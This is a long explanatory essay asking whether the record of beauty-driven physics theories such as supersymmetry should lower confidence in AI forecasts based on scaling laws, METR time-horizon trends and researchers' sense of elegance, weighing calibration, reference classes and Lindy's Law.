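# Does the record of beauty-driven physics count against AI forecasts based on elegance or smooth trends?

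## What is being compared

A beauty-driven theory is one that scientists favour largely for its elegance, symmetry, simplicity or naturalness before data support it. The best-known recent example is supersymmetry, the proposal in particle physics that every known particle has a partner whose spin (its built-in angular momentum) differs by one half. For decades many physicists expected experiments to find these partners, but so far none has. Some physicists have also argued for a multiverse, a collection of universes or regions in which physical constants may differ, but most claims about it still lack a test. In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder blamed support for both ideas on a habit of treating mathematical beauty as a guide to truth.

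Forecasts of artificial intelligence also rely on simplicity. Some forecasters extend a curve that has stayed smooth for years, while some researchers reason from a conviction about how any intelligent system must work. Whether the disappointments in physics should make us trust these forecasts less depends first on what "elegance" means in each field.

### Supersymmetry, naturalness and the multiverse

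Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as the electrons and quarks that make up matter, and bosons, such as the photon, which carries the electromagnetic force. In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the equations unchanged. Supersymmetry adds a symmetry that swaps fermions and bosons. It gives each known particle a "superpartner" of the opposite kind and covers matter and force in one scheme. That unity is much of what physicists found beautiful. They also had a precedent in the standard model, the accepted theory of the known particles. In *Has elegance betrayed physics?* (2018), a review of Hossenfelder's book, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek pointed out that symmetry is at the core of the standard model and helped physicists discover it.

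Naturalness, the expectation that a theory's observed values should not depend on delicate cancellations between its parameters, gave them a more technical reason. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2019) gives a numerical example in *Lost in Math?*, another review of the book. If a theory gets 0.000001 for some quantity by subtracting 1,000,000 from 1,000,000.000001, changing the thirteenth digit of the larger number from 1 to 2 doubles the result. A physicist who values naturalness will suspect that such a theory has left something out.

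The mass of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, is a real case of this kind. Quantum fluctuations push the calculated mass too high by a factor of about a hundred trillion. To recover the observed mass, a theorist has to subtract a term that matches the fluctuations for fourteen digits and differs in the fifteenth. Supersymmetry removes the need for this because the large contributions of particles and their superpartners cancel. The remainder grows with the superpartners' masses, so the theory stays natural only if they are not much heavier than the Higgs boson. This gave experimenters a range of masses to search, and the Large Hadron Collider has found no superpartner in that range.

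The idea of a multiverse grew out of two lines of work. Many models of inflation, a brief burst of accelerating expansion that cosmologists place in the very early universe, produce a vast number of separate "bubble" universes. In the 1980s, string theorists, who try to describe all particles and forces within one framework, hoped that only one consistent version of their theory would exist. They instead found an enormous number of possible ground states, often estimated at 10^500, which seem to differ in their physical constants. If the two ideas are combined, the constants may vary from one bubble to the next.

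The appeal of a multiverse is less obvious than that of supersymmetry. Physicists who could find no natural explanation for a constant thought it ugly to put the number in by hand. In a multiverse they don't have to, because the constant takes many values in many places, and observers see one that allows observers to exist. The drawback is that observers don't see any of the other values.

Butterfield thinks Hossenfelder portrays physicists as more naive than they are, and that those who appeal to beauty treat it as a fallible guide shaped by past successes. Besides its beauty, supersymmetry offered a candidate for dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity, and string theorists cite calculations about black holes more readily than elegance. If beauty was only part of the case for these theories, their failures are only partly evidence against beauty as a guide.

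### Scaling laws and time horizons

Training loss is a model's average error at predicting its data, such as the next word in a text. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating that loss to model size, data or computing power. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same fraction. As a hypothetical example, if each doubling of computing power cut the loss by 5%, ten doublings (about a thousand times the computing power) would cut it by about 40%.

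To forecast with such a law, researchers train a series of small models, fit the formula to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model that has not been built yet. Predicting a date also requires an assumption about how fast computing power will grow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the researchers checked it. Forecasting abilities requires one more assumption, because loss is an error rate and doesn't directly show what a system can do. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report of 2020 estimated when computers would match the human brain's computing capacity, and used this to arrive at a median date of about 2050 for human-level systems. Later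 updates moved the date earlier. Sarma and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated that brain-sized computing power leads to general intelligence.

A time horizon measures performance on tasks rather than loss. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long each takes. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against the human times, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the system works alone (it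 usually finishes much faster than a person), and it doesn't mean that the system can do every two-hour office job.

Forecasters can extend the trend by doubling the present horizon once for every doubling time that will pass. In January 2026 the longest horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. At that rate the horizon would grow 3.6-fold in a year, to about 18 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of this type. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

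The result depends a good deal on the starting date, which someone has to choose. Fitting only the models released from 2023 on shortens the doubling time to about 131 days, and the same five hours become about 35. Capabilities at the top of the range are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

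### Four meanings of elegance in an AI forecast

An elegance argument is an argument that a claim is probably true because it is simple, unified or beautiful. In AI forecasting, "elegant" can refer to quite different things.

Elegance can mean a short formula. Scaling laws are the clearest example, since a few fitted numbers cover models of very different sizes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, compared the relationship to a law of physics. The likeness is real, but it hides a difference in how people arrived at the formula. In *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan (2025) distinguishes research that looks for patterns in measurements from research that derives consequences from first principles, and places scaling laws in the first group. Researchers noticed the regularity before they admired it. Greenspan also warns that theoretical physicists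 tend to overvalue simplicity, and that web data may be too messy for that preference to help them.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot has a different appeal. Each equal step on a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so anything that doubles at a steady rate plots as a straight line, which is easy to extend by eye. METR's horizons look like this, and METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, as METR acknowledges, so a straight stretch cannot by itself rule out a later levelling-off. The line could also bend upwards. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration of AI research by AI compounds. That conclusion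 depends mostly on the assumption of compounding.

Some forecasts are elegant in that they trace all progress to one cause. The standard example is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go two decades later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes each result to the falling cost of computation. He argues that hand-built knowledge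 helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a method that can use more computing power overtakes it.

Sutton's essay is an interpretation of history, based on cases he picked after the results were known. It gives no rate or date, so a forecaster who wants to get from "computation wins in the long run" to a particular year needs another source for the year.

Lastly, elegance can mean a researcher's sense of how intelligence must work. Sutskever, who co-wrote several of the most influential papers in deep learning, told Patel that he decides what to work on by looking for "beauty, simplicity, elegance" and correct inspiration from the brain. The artificial neuron seems right to him because the brain has so many neurons, whereas the brain's folds probably don't matter. An idea with enough of this beauty supports what he called a top-down belief, which "sustains you when the experiments contradict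 you". Such a belief is useful because a bug in the code can make a good idea fail in an experiment, and a researcher who always trusted the data would drop the idea too soon.

Of the four, this is the most like a beauty-driven theory in physics, because the confidence comes before the data and can outlast some contrary results. It may be a sensible way to choose experiments, but it becomes a forecast when the researcher uses it to say which methods will or will not reach human-level ability. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, has argued, for example, that language models which predict one token (a word or piece of a word) after another cannot reach that level because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun's estimate that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

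Elegance in AI does not always favour early dates. Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and LeCun's sense of what intelligence requires is a reason to expect today's methods to stall. Sutton told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, which gives anyone who agrees with him grounds to distrust an architecture recommended for its resemblance to thought. Discounting "elegance" in general would therefore count against people on opposing sides of the same dispute.

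### Confirmed, refuted and untested predictions

Suppose a woman who has lost her keys predicts that they are in the kitchen. If she finds them there, the prediction is confirmed. If she searches the kitchen thoroughly and finds nothing, it is refuted. If she has not looked yet, it is untested. Calling a prediction "unconfirmed" does not tell the reader whether it was refuted or is still untested.

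A failed search can rule out a specific claim while leaving a broader one open, though with fewer ways to be true. Supersymmetry is in much the same position. Butterfield counts predictions that the superpartners would be fairly light as false, while Wilczek in 2018 called supersymmetry a live possibility. These views are compatible because superpartners could still exist at other masses. Most multiverse claims have not yet been tested.

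### Reference classes and calibration

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates how likely a new case is to succeed. The estimate depends on whether untested cases count as failures. Suppose that, of twenty beauty-driven theories, experiments have confirmed four and refuted six, and ten remain untested. The success rate is 40% if only the settled cases count, and 20% if the untested ones count as failures. Applying either rate to an AI forecast also requires an argument that the forecast belongs in the same reference class.

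Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 70% each, about seven should come true. If only three did, that would suggest overconfidence. But ten forecasts are a small sample, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster making ten unrelated forecasts at 70% would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time.

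No such sample exists for the largest AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record at predicting artificial general intelligence, by which they mean roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. This explains why people look for a record in another field. But Sarma and colleagues also think historical analogies are of limited value for an event without precedent, which is a reason to doubt that people will find a record that fits.

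### The question and three answers

The question is how much the physics record should change a reader's probability for an AI forecast, and for which forecasts. A reader who lowers a forecast's probability from 60% to 55% after learning about supersymmetry has treated the record as weak evidence, while one who lowers it to 30% has treated it as strong evidence. The size of the change may well differ between forecasts of the next model's training loss, next year's time horizon and general intelligence by 2030. Less trust in a forecast also doesn't always mean expecting a later date, since a trend can fail by speeding up.

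One answer is that readers should have less confidence in all forecasts that rely on elegance or smoothness, because able physicists treated similar qualities as evidence and were wrong for decades. Another is that readers should judge AI trends by their own record, which new models extend every few months, and give physics little weight. The third is that readers should discount only the steps of a forecast that haven't been tested against data, such as the step from a falling loss to general intelligence.

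## The case for lowering confidence

Set out in full, the argument for the first answer, a discount on every forecast that relies on elegance or smoothness, goes like this:

1. Many able physicists treated the beauty of a theory as evidence that it was true.
2. They kept much of this trust after experiments failed to find what they expected.
3. They kept it because they shared a taste, because popular theories helped their careers, and because they could adjust a theory after a bad result. These things can happen in any field.
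4. They do happen in AI forecasting.
5. So an elegance argument about AI deserves less weight than its supporters give it.

The conclusion applies only to the confidence that elegance adds to a forecast. Suppose a reader would give a forecast a 40% chance on other grounds but raises that to 60% because it is elegant. Halving the weight given to elegance lowers the figure to about 50%. A reader who already gave elegance no weight would stay at 40%.

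### What Hossenfelder thinks went wrong

The claims about physics come mainly from Hossenfelder, who interviewed about a dozen physicists for *Lost in Math*. She said in a 2018 Science Friday radio interview, *In Physics, Beauty May Be Overrated*, that theorists more or less agree on what they find beautiful. They want a theory to be natural and to draw surprising consequences from few assumptions. She calls a theory natural if its numbers are neither much larger nor much smaller than 1. On the podcast Beauty At Work, she said that naturalness had turned out to be basically "a beauty ideal".

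Hossenfelder accepts choosing the simpler of two theories that explain the same data. She objects to looking for a theory that is simple in absolute terms, because she sees no reason why a theory with few axioms should describe nature better than one with many. Einstein's success doesn't provide such a reason, because although he admired the beauty of general relativity, he also had a real problem to solve, since special relativity contradicted Newton's theory of gravity.

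A sense of beauty can also mislead people about which facts need explaining. Butterfield recalls that Johannes Kepler tried to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits by fitting regular solids between them. Astronomers now regard those sizes as accidents of the solar system's history.

Hossenfelder grants that relying on beauty was reasonable in the 1980s, after the success of the standard model. She objects that physicists didn't reconsider after 30 or 40 years without success. In *Long Lost Love*, a mostly critical review of her book, the particle physicist Sheldon Glashow (2019) gives evidence of how firmly they believed in supersymmetry. He quotes the physicists Joseph Lykken and Maria Spiropulu as reporting that most of the world's particle physicists thought it "must be true".

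String theory is different because experiments have not refuted it. In Scientific American's *How Physics Lost Its Way*, the journalist John Horgan describes asking the string theorist Edward Witten in 1991 how anyone could test the theory. Witten stressed its elegance and said that "good wrong ideas are extremely scarce". In 2014 he still thought the theory was on the right track. He had stayed confident for 23 years without evidence, which is less troubling than staying confident after a failed prediction. Not every physicist stayed confident when supersymmetry failed to appear. Appell (2018), reviewing Hossenfelder's book for *Physics World*, singles out Michael Krämer, who worked on supersymmetry and told her that he was "honestly confused".

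Hossenfelder's explanation is partly about careers. A beautiful theory attracts attention and therefore citations, which institutions use to judge whether work is important. Once a research community is big enough, it can keep attracting money whether or not its theory succeeds. The expense of experiments makes this worse. Appell cites an estimate that finding the Higgs boson cost $13.25 billion. At such prices, experimenters rely on theorists to tell them where to look, so the theorists' taste influences which data anyone collects.

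Physicists also rush to work on new results. In December 2015 data from the Large Hadron Collider hinted at an unknown particle that decayed into two photons. According to Butterfield, theorists posted ten papers about it the day after the announcement and about five hundred within eight months. The signal was a statistical fluke. Butterfield thinks it rational to examine an anomaly closely when new data are so scarce, but finds the amount of effort worrying. The episode is good evidence of herding, though it has little to do with beauty.

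Supersymmetry is the clearest example of the freedom to adjust a theory. As searches found nothing, theorists proposed "split", "twisted", "constrained" and other versions, but Glashow judges that none of them has helped. Hossenfelder describes a larger adjustment, in which physicists who had failed to find natural explanations turned to the multiverse.

Glashow disagrees with her about the cause. He blames politics more than beauty, because in 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider that would have had three times the energy of the one physicists eventually used. If he is right, the problem may have been the lack of a powerful enough collider rather than poor judgement. But Glashow also accepts that superpartners, if they exist, are too heavy to do the jobs that theorists invented them for, so even if a larger collider found them, that would not vindicate the original argument. Nor did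 all physicists find supersymmetry beautiful. Glashow doesn't, since it doubles the number of particles and arbitrary parameters.

### Do the same causes operate in AI?

Beauty has misled people outside physics too. In *When does the quest for beauty lead science astray?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) gives examples from his own work. In one type of statistical analysis, researchers must state what they assume about a quantity before they see the data. For years, many chose convenient formulas that seemed natural and neutral. Statisticians realised only fairly recently that these formulas involved strong assumptions. Gelman expects that people in other fields could tell similar stories.

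Hossenfelder's criticism is much narrower. She told Science Friday that she meant the foundations of physics, where useful data are scarce, and that theorists in other fields rely less on beauty because they have experiments to guide them. AI researchers have plenty of data, so applying her argument to them requires showing either that they follow their taste anyway or that their data don't bear on the question they want to answer. Hossenfelder takes progress in AI seriously. The post *ai rapidly gets smarter and makes some of us dumber* (2025) summarises a video in which she reviewed several recent advances, including benchmark results for Grok 3.

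Some of the incentives she describes exist in AI. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment. More data and computing power will reliably produce something, he argued, whereas research may produce nothing. He also thought that the word "scaling" had shaped the field because people took it as guidance on what to do. Sutskever has his own incentives, since he stopped competing on scale to run a company that raises money on the promise of a different approach. Investors were valuing it at $32 billion when Meta tried to buy it.

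The claim that scaling works can also be adjusted by changing what counts as scaling. "Scaling" first meant pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it now also covers reinforcement learning. Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't even call this scaling, and that with an entirely new training method it would be unclear whether a company was scaling or just using its resources. If any improvement that uses a lot of computing power counts as scaling, no result could show that scaling had stopped working. This objection doesn't apply to a formula that predicts a particular loss for a particular model.

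The evidence of a shared mood is harder to interpret. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recounts that in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people in AI began to expect transformative systems soon. By the second half of the year, they expected them later than they had before those models came out. Wiblin asks whether this was just a change of mood or a response to unexpected research results. A change of mood would support the comparison with physics, though these forecasters changed their minds twice in a year instead of holding on to a belief for decades.

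### "Situational Awareness" and the list of failed predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that computing clusters and algorithms were both improving fast and that neither was close to a limit. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps such as a model's lack of memory or inability to use computer tools. He predicted that together these would take AI past human ability at almost all tasks by 2027. AI systems would then improve themselves and set off an "intelligence explosion", with extremely rapid progress in science and the economy.

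The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Aaronson was a friend of Aschenbrenner's and had worked with him at OpenAI, so his praise is weak evidence of how outsiders saw the argument.

A less friendly reply, Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), came about two weeks later. It accepts that AI will soon outsmart people, mainly because human thinking is slow and full of mistakes, and that AI will be able to improve its own algorithms soon afterwards. But it rejects the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicts, arguing that he underestimates the need for energy and data.

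Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to use 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. A typical power plant delivers about 1 gigawatt. He thought about 1,200 new gas wells could supply the 100 gigawatts. The essayist replies that approving the plans, making the components and moving the materials are all slow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took years and $20 million just to plan its next collider.

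The essayist points out that language models have already learned from much of what is online. They lack knowledge that people hold in their heads and facts about physical objects that video doesn't capture. Aschenbrenner's solution was to have robots collect new data and build factories for more robots. The essayist asks where the first factories would get their materials if more robots have to mine and transport them, and says a robot workforce would take "decades at best".

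The concession has held up well. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from unpublished research problems. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them, and by the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. The model could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them.

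The objection about data was partly right. Sutskever agreed in 2025 that the supply of text for pre-training is finite, but companies turned to reinforcement learning and the models kept improving. The energy forecasts for 2028 and 2030 and the prediction of an intelligence explosion remain untested.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The Nautilus essayist accepts most of the direction but disputes the speed. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is more sceptical. He thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the hope that models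 will design better models a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. An idea that survives for sixty years without success looks like a beauty-driven theory, but for most of that time nobody could have tested this one, because no machine could do useful AI research.

The essayist also asks what we can extrapolate from "a trend of wrong predictions", and lists three:

| Who | When | Prediction |
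|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, economist and AI pioneer | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years |
| Marvin Minsky, cognitive scientist | 1970s | Human-level machine intelligence in a few years |
| Vernor Vinge, computer scientist and novelist | 1993 | A technological singularity within 30 years |

The essayist concludes from the predictions of Simon, Minsky and Vinge that people in frontier research tend to greatly overestimate how fast the world can change. Simon and Minsky were plainly wrong. Vinge's case is less clear, because he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event he predicted came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not arrived. Three examples chosen by a critic cannot show how often such predictions fail. They also leave out forecasts that were too cautious, such as those Cotra has since admitted to. Systematic surveys of past predictions are a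 better guide.

### Sutskever's top-down belief

When an experiment contradicts a top-down belief, Sutskever decides whether to keep looking for a bug by asking whether something like the idea has to work. This can be rational up to a point. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of an idea, and an experiment will fail 30% of the time if the idea is right, because of bugs, and 95% of the time if it is wrong. After one failure the researcher should be about 56% sure, which is enough to justify more debugging. After two independent failures the figure is about 29%, and after three it is about 11%. Beauty may justify a high starting figure, but it doesn't justify keeping that figure after repeated failures, which a researcher who loves the idea might do by blaming a bug every time.

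The physicist Paul Dirac gave similar advice in 1963. He held that having beautiful equations matters more than having them fit experiment, because a mismatch may come from some minor feature that later work will sort out. His example was Erwin Schrödinger's first wave equation, which took account of relativity but gave the wrong results for hydrogen. Schrödinger put it aside, not knowing that the trouble came from the electron's spin, which physicists had yet to discover. Dirac thus expected to find the fault in an incomplete theory, while Sutskever expects to find it in the code. Code is much easier to check, because a programmer can fix a bug and run the experiment again, while a physicist who thinks that superpartners are just out of reach may need a new collider.

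Sutskever's taste affects his forecasts as well as his choice of experiments. Patel raised a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggesting that it may be hard to train a model to judge, partway through a long task, how well it is doing. Sutskever replied that this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". Later Patel argued that the first company to build a system that learns like a person could put copies of it into every job. Sutskever called the argument valid, but had a "strong intuition" that things would go differently. He offered no evidence against either objection. He was more cautious about his own company's ideas, saying he wanted to investigate whether they were as promising as they looked.

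In the same interview, Sutskever's taste led him to predict a break from the trend. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research. He thought today's models generalise far worse than people do, and he expected the current approach to stall. He put a system able to learn as well as a person 5 to 20 years away. Someone extrapolating the trend would have expected more progress from the existing methods. A reader who distrusts Sutskever's sense of beauty therefore has less reason to expect a stall, and may trust the trend more.

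### Physicists in scaling research

The two fields are also linked more directly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper that made these formulas famous, had two theoretical physicists among its authors, Jared Kaplan (the lead author) and Sam McCandlish. They may have brought a physicist's love of simple laws with them.

Their background alone proves little. Physicists also learn to fit power laws to measurements, which is what the paper required, and a formula's accuracy doesn't depend on who proposed it. Hossenfelder had similar training and became a leading critic of arguments from beauty. She found younger physicists more pragmatic than their elders, partly because they grew up with numerical calculations. Sutskever, who relies on beauty more openly than anyone else discussed here, trained in computer science. The link would matter more if forecasters with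 a physics background were more overconfident than others working from the same data.

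## The case for judging AI trends by their own record

METR's trend line summarises measurements of how a series of AI systems performed on a set of tasks. Physicists had no such measurements of superpartners, the particles predicted by supersymmetry. They inferred the particles partly from the principle that a good theory should be natural, and then looked for them. People who would judge AI trends by their own record therefore consider supersymmetry a poor guide to whether METR's line will continue.

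Extending the line still goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has measured the models that don't exist yet. But the calculation that turns a five-hour horizon into 18 hours a year later doesn't depend on whether the forecaster finds the line beautiful. Taste can still affect the choice of starting date, but the forecast is a specific number that anyone can compare with the result a year later.

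### How quickly an error shows up

If the trend had stopped on the day of the forecast, the longest horizon a year later would still be 5 hours instead of 18. Even imprecise measurements would probably soon reveal a gap that large. Physicists had to wait far longer for evidence. They were already planning the Large Hadron Collider in the 1980s, and it began high-energy collisions in 2010.

In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania posted a paper arguing that METR's trend was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), those models showed that the exponential trend was continuing.

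Frequent tests also limit how much the physics record can matter. Suppose one reader is 70% sure that the trend is reliable, while another, impressed by the failure of supersymmetry, is only 50% sure. Both think that a new model will land near the line 90% of the time if the trend is reliable and 50% of the time if it isn't. After five models in a row land near the line, the first reader should be about 98% sure and the second about 95%, so their disagreement shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 3. This calculation slightly overstates the effect, because it treats the five results as independent when the models face many of the same tasks. Starting opinions matter much more when results come only once in a decade or two.

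### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

We can't tell from a trend's good record when it will end. People who doubt AI forecasts often point out that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out exponential and then flatten. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026.

Alexander agrees that growth must flatten eventually. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limits, and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. But he thinks forecasters repeatedly expect the flattening too early. His examples are the Pennsylvania paper, the United Nations' projections of birth rates, and official forecasts of solar power.

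### Birth rates

Alexander says that birth rates in some countries keep falling at a constant rate while the UN keeps predicting that the fall will slow. The blog Do the Math (2024) had already compared UN projections made between 2010 and 2019 with the UN's later figures for the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36. The UN kept projecting that both rates would recover, which was less accurate than projecting that they would level off. India's rate fell smoothly from 2.60 to 2.11, but the UN still expected a slower decline.

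The blog chose most of these countries because their rates had fallen the furthest, so the projections were likely to look too high. It also found that projections were too high for China, India and the United States, which it included for their size. But a researcher who commented on the post reported that fertility had fallen less than the UN anticipated in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated. The UN has a good record of projecting world population. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most projections since 1968 were within 1% to 2% of the later estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. This is partly because errors for different regions cancelled out.

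South Korea's fertility decline wasn't constant either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Lowest Fertility Rate Worldwide* (2020), fertility hit a low of 1.09 in 2005, recovered slightly over the next ten years and began to decline clearly only in 2015. So a demographer who projected in 2012 that fertility would recover was extending the recent trend. In *A Targeted Approach to Increasing Fertility*, Kim and Staetsky (2017) still saw signs of recovery.

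South Korea's own statisticians later made the opposite mistake. In 2021 they forecast that the fertility rate would bottom out at 0.7 in 2024 and then rise. By December 2023 they expected it to keep falling, to 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). The rate was 0.72 in 2023, according to the OECD, and births began to rise in July 2024, about seven months after the statisticians had abandoned a nearly correct forecast. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) gives a rate of 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. Alexander mentions in passing that South Korea's decline may have ended, but the case is a real counterexample because these forecasters expected the turn too late.

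### Solar power

The solar example holds up better. The forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* (Alexander's essay wrongly credits a "World Energy Organization"). Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the forecasts from successive editions against the solar capacity actually added worldwide each year. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports his conclusion that the agency had been too pessimistic every year since 2002.

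*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how this happened. The agency's main scenario kept annual installations roughly flat. When the next year's figure was higher, the agency moved the starting point up and drew another flat line. The 2018 edition projected that annual installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

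The agency's shorter-range forecasts for all renewable power show the same pattern. They matter because the agency's scenarios can be defended as showing what would follow from a given set of policies, rather than as predictions. Carbon Brief reported that after the world added a record 153 gigawatts in 2015, the agency forecast additions of 148 for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018. The agency later raised its growth forecast by 76% in the two years to 2022, though it attributed the last and largest revision to the energy crisis and new policies, which it could hardly have foreseen.

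### Lindy's Law

Alexander says the best way to estimate how long a trend will last is to understand what drives it, as an epidemiologist does by looking at the infection rate and the number of people still susceptible. AI forecasters understand only some of what drives AI progress. They know what data centres cost, but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data.

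Alexander proposes Lindy's Law for someone who regards the whole process as a mystery. Under this rule, a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. If a sign said that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the last hour of the wait would be a remarkable coincidence. If the sign said ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour would be quite likely.

Alexander counts the AI trend as seven years old, dating it from 2019. Treat today as a random moment in the trend's life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. If the trend lasts exactly *t* more years, its whole life is 7 + *t* years, and the share already over is 7/(7 + *t*). If it lasts longer, the share is smaller. The chance that a random fraction between 0 and 1 is below some value equals that value, so:

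chance that the trend lasts at least *t* more years = 7/(7 + *t*)

For two years the formula gives 7/9, which leaves a 2/9 chance that the trend ends sooner, or about 22%, as Alexander says. For seven years it gives one half, so the median is seven more years. Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the philosopher Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the average is infinite, because very long lifetimes remain too likely. For example, the formula gives the trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years.

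The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this formula famous by applying it to everything from the Berlin Wall to the human species. The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found a mistake in the derivation. The argument about a random moment is valid when we don't know something's age, but once we do, we should use whatever we know about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves picked six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age. The formula gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, but Caves would have won every bet, because all six dogs had died by 2008. Caves still considers the formula the best available when we can't identify any typical lifespan.

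Ord describes another derivation, based on work by Pierre-Simon Laplace, that doesn't need the random moment. It assumes that a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at first. Each year that the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. After seven years, this method gives a 20% chance that the trend ends within the next two, close to Alexander's 22%.

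Gott's own tests are less impressive than they sound because his ranges are so wide. He gave each of 44 New York plays a 95% range for how much longer it would run. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges. He did about as well with 313 world leaders. But each range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the method would predict that it lasts between about nine more weeks and 273 more years.

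We also know more about AI than the formula assumes. The computing power used for leading models has grown at least fourfold a year, and seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 16,000. Money or electricity may well run out first. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the details expect the current rate of scaling to be possible for only another few years, possibly followed by an acceleration if AI begins to improve itself. He would reply that a sceptic who raises such limits is no longer arguing from ignorance, and should explain how their model of AI progress differs from the ones forecasters have already built.

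### Hand-picked examples, starting dates and the wrong measure

Alexander chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out. A critic could make an opposite list, starting with the airspeed record and the South Korean forecast of 2023. To find out how often trends last, somebody would have to choose a sample of them before looking at the outcomes. The charts also contain less evidence than they seem to. Each shows many wrong forecasts, but the UN repeated one assumption about low birth rates and the energy agency repeated one about solar installations, so the charts show something closer to two mistakes than to dozens. Alexander can reply that he only needs to show that "growth must flatten eventually" doesn't supply a date. Two expert institutions got the date wrong for years, and the South Korean statisticians got it wrong in the other direction, which supports him.

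The starting date is a bigger problem for the 22%, as reworking the sum with other dates shows:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within 2 years | Chance that it ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% | 63% |
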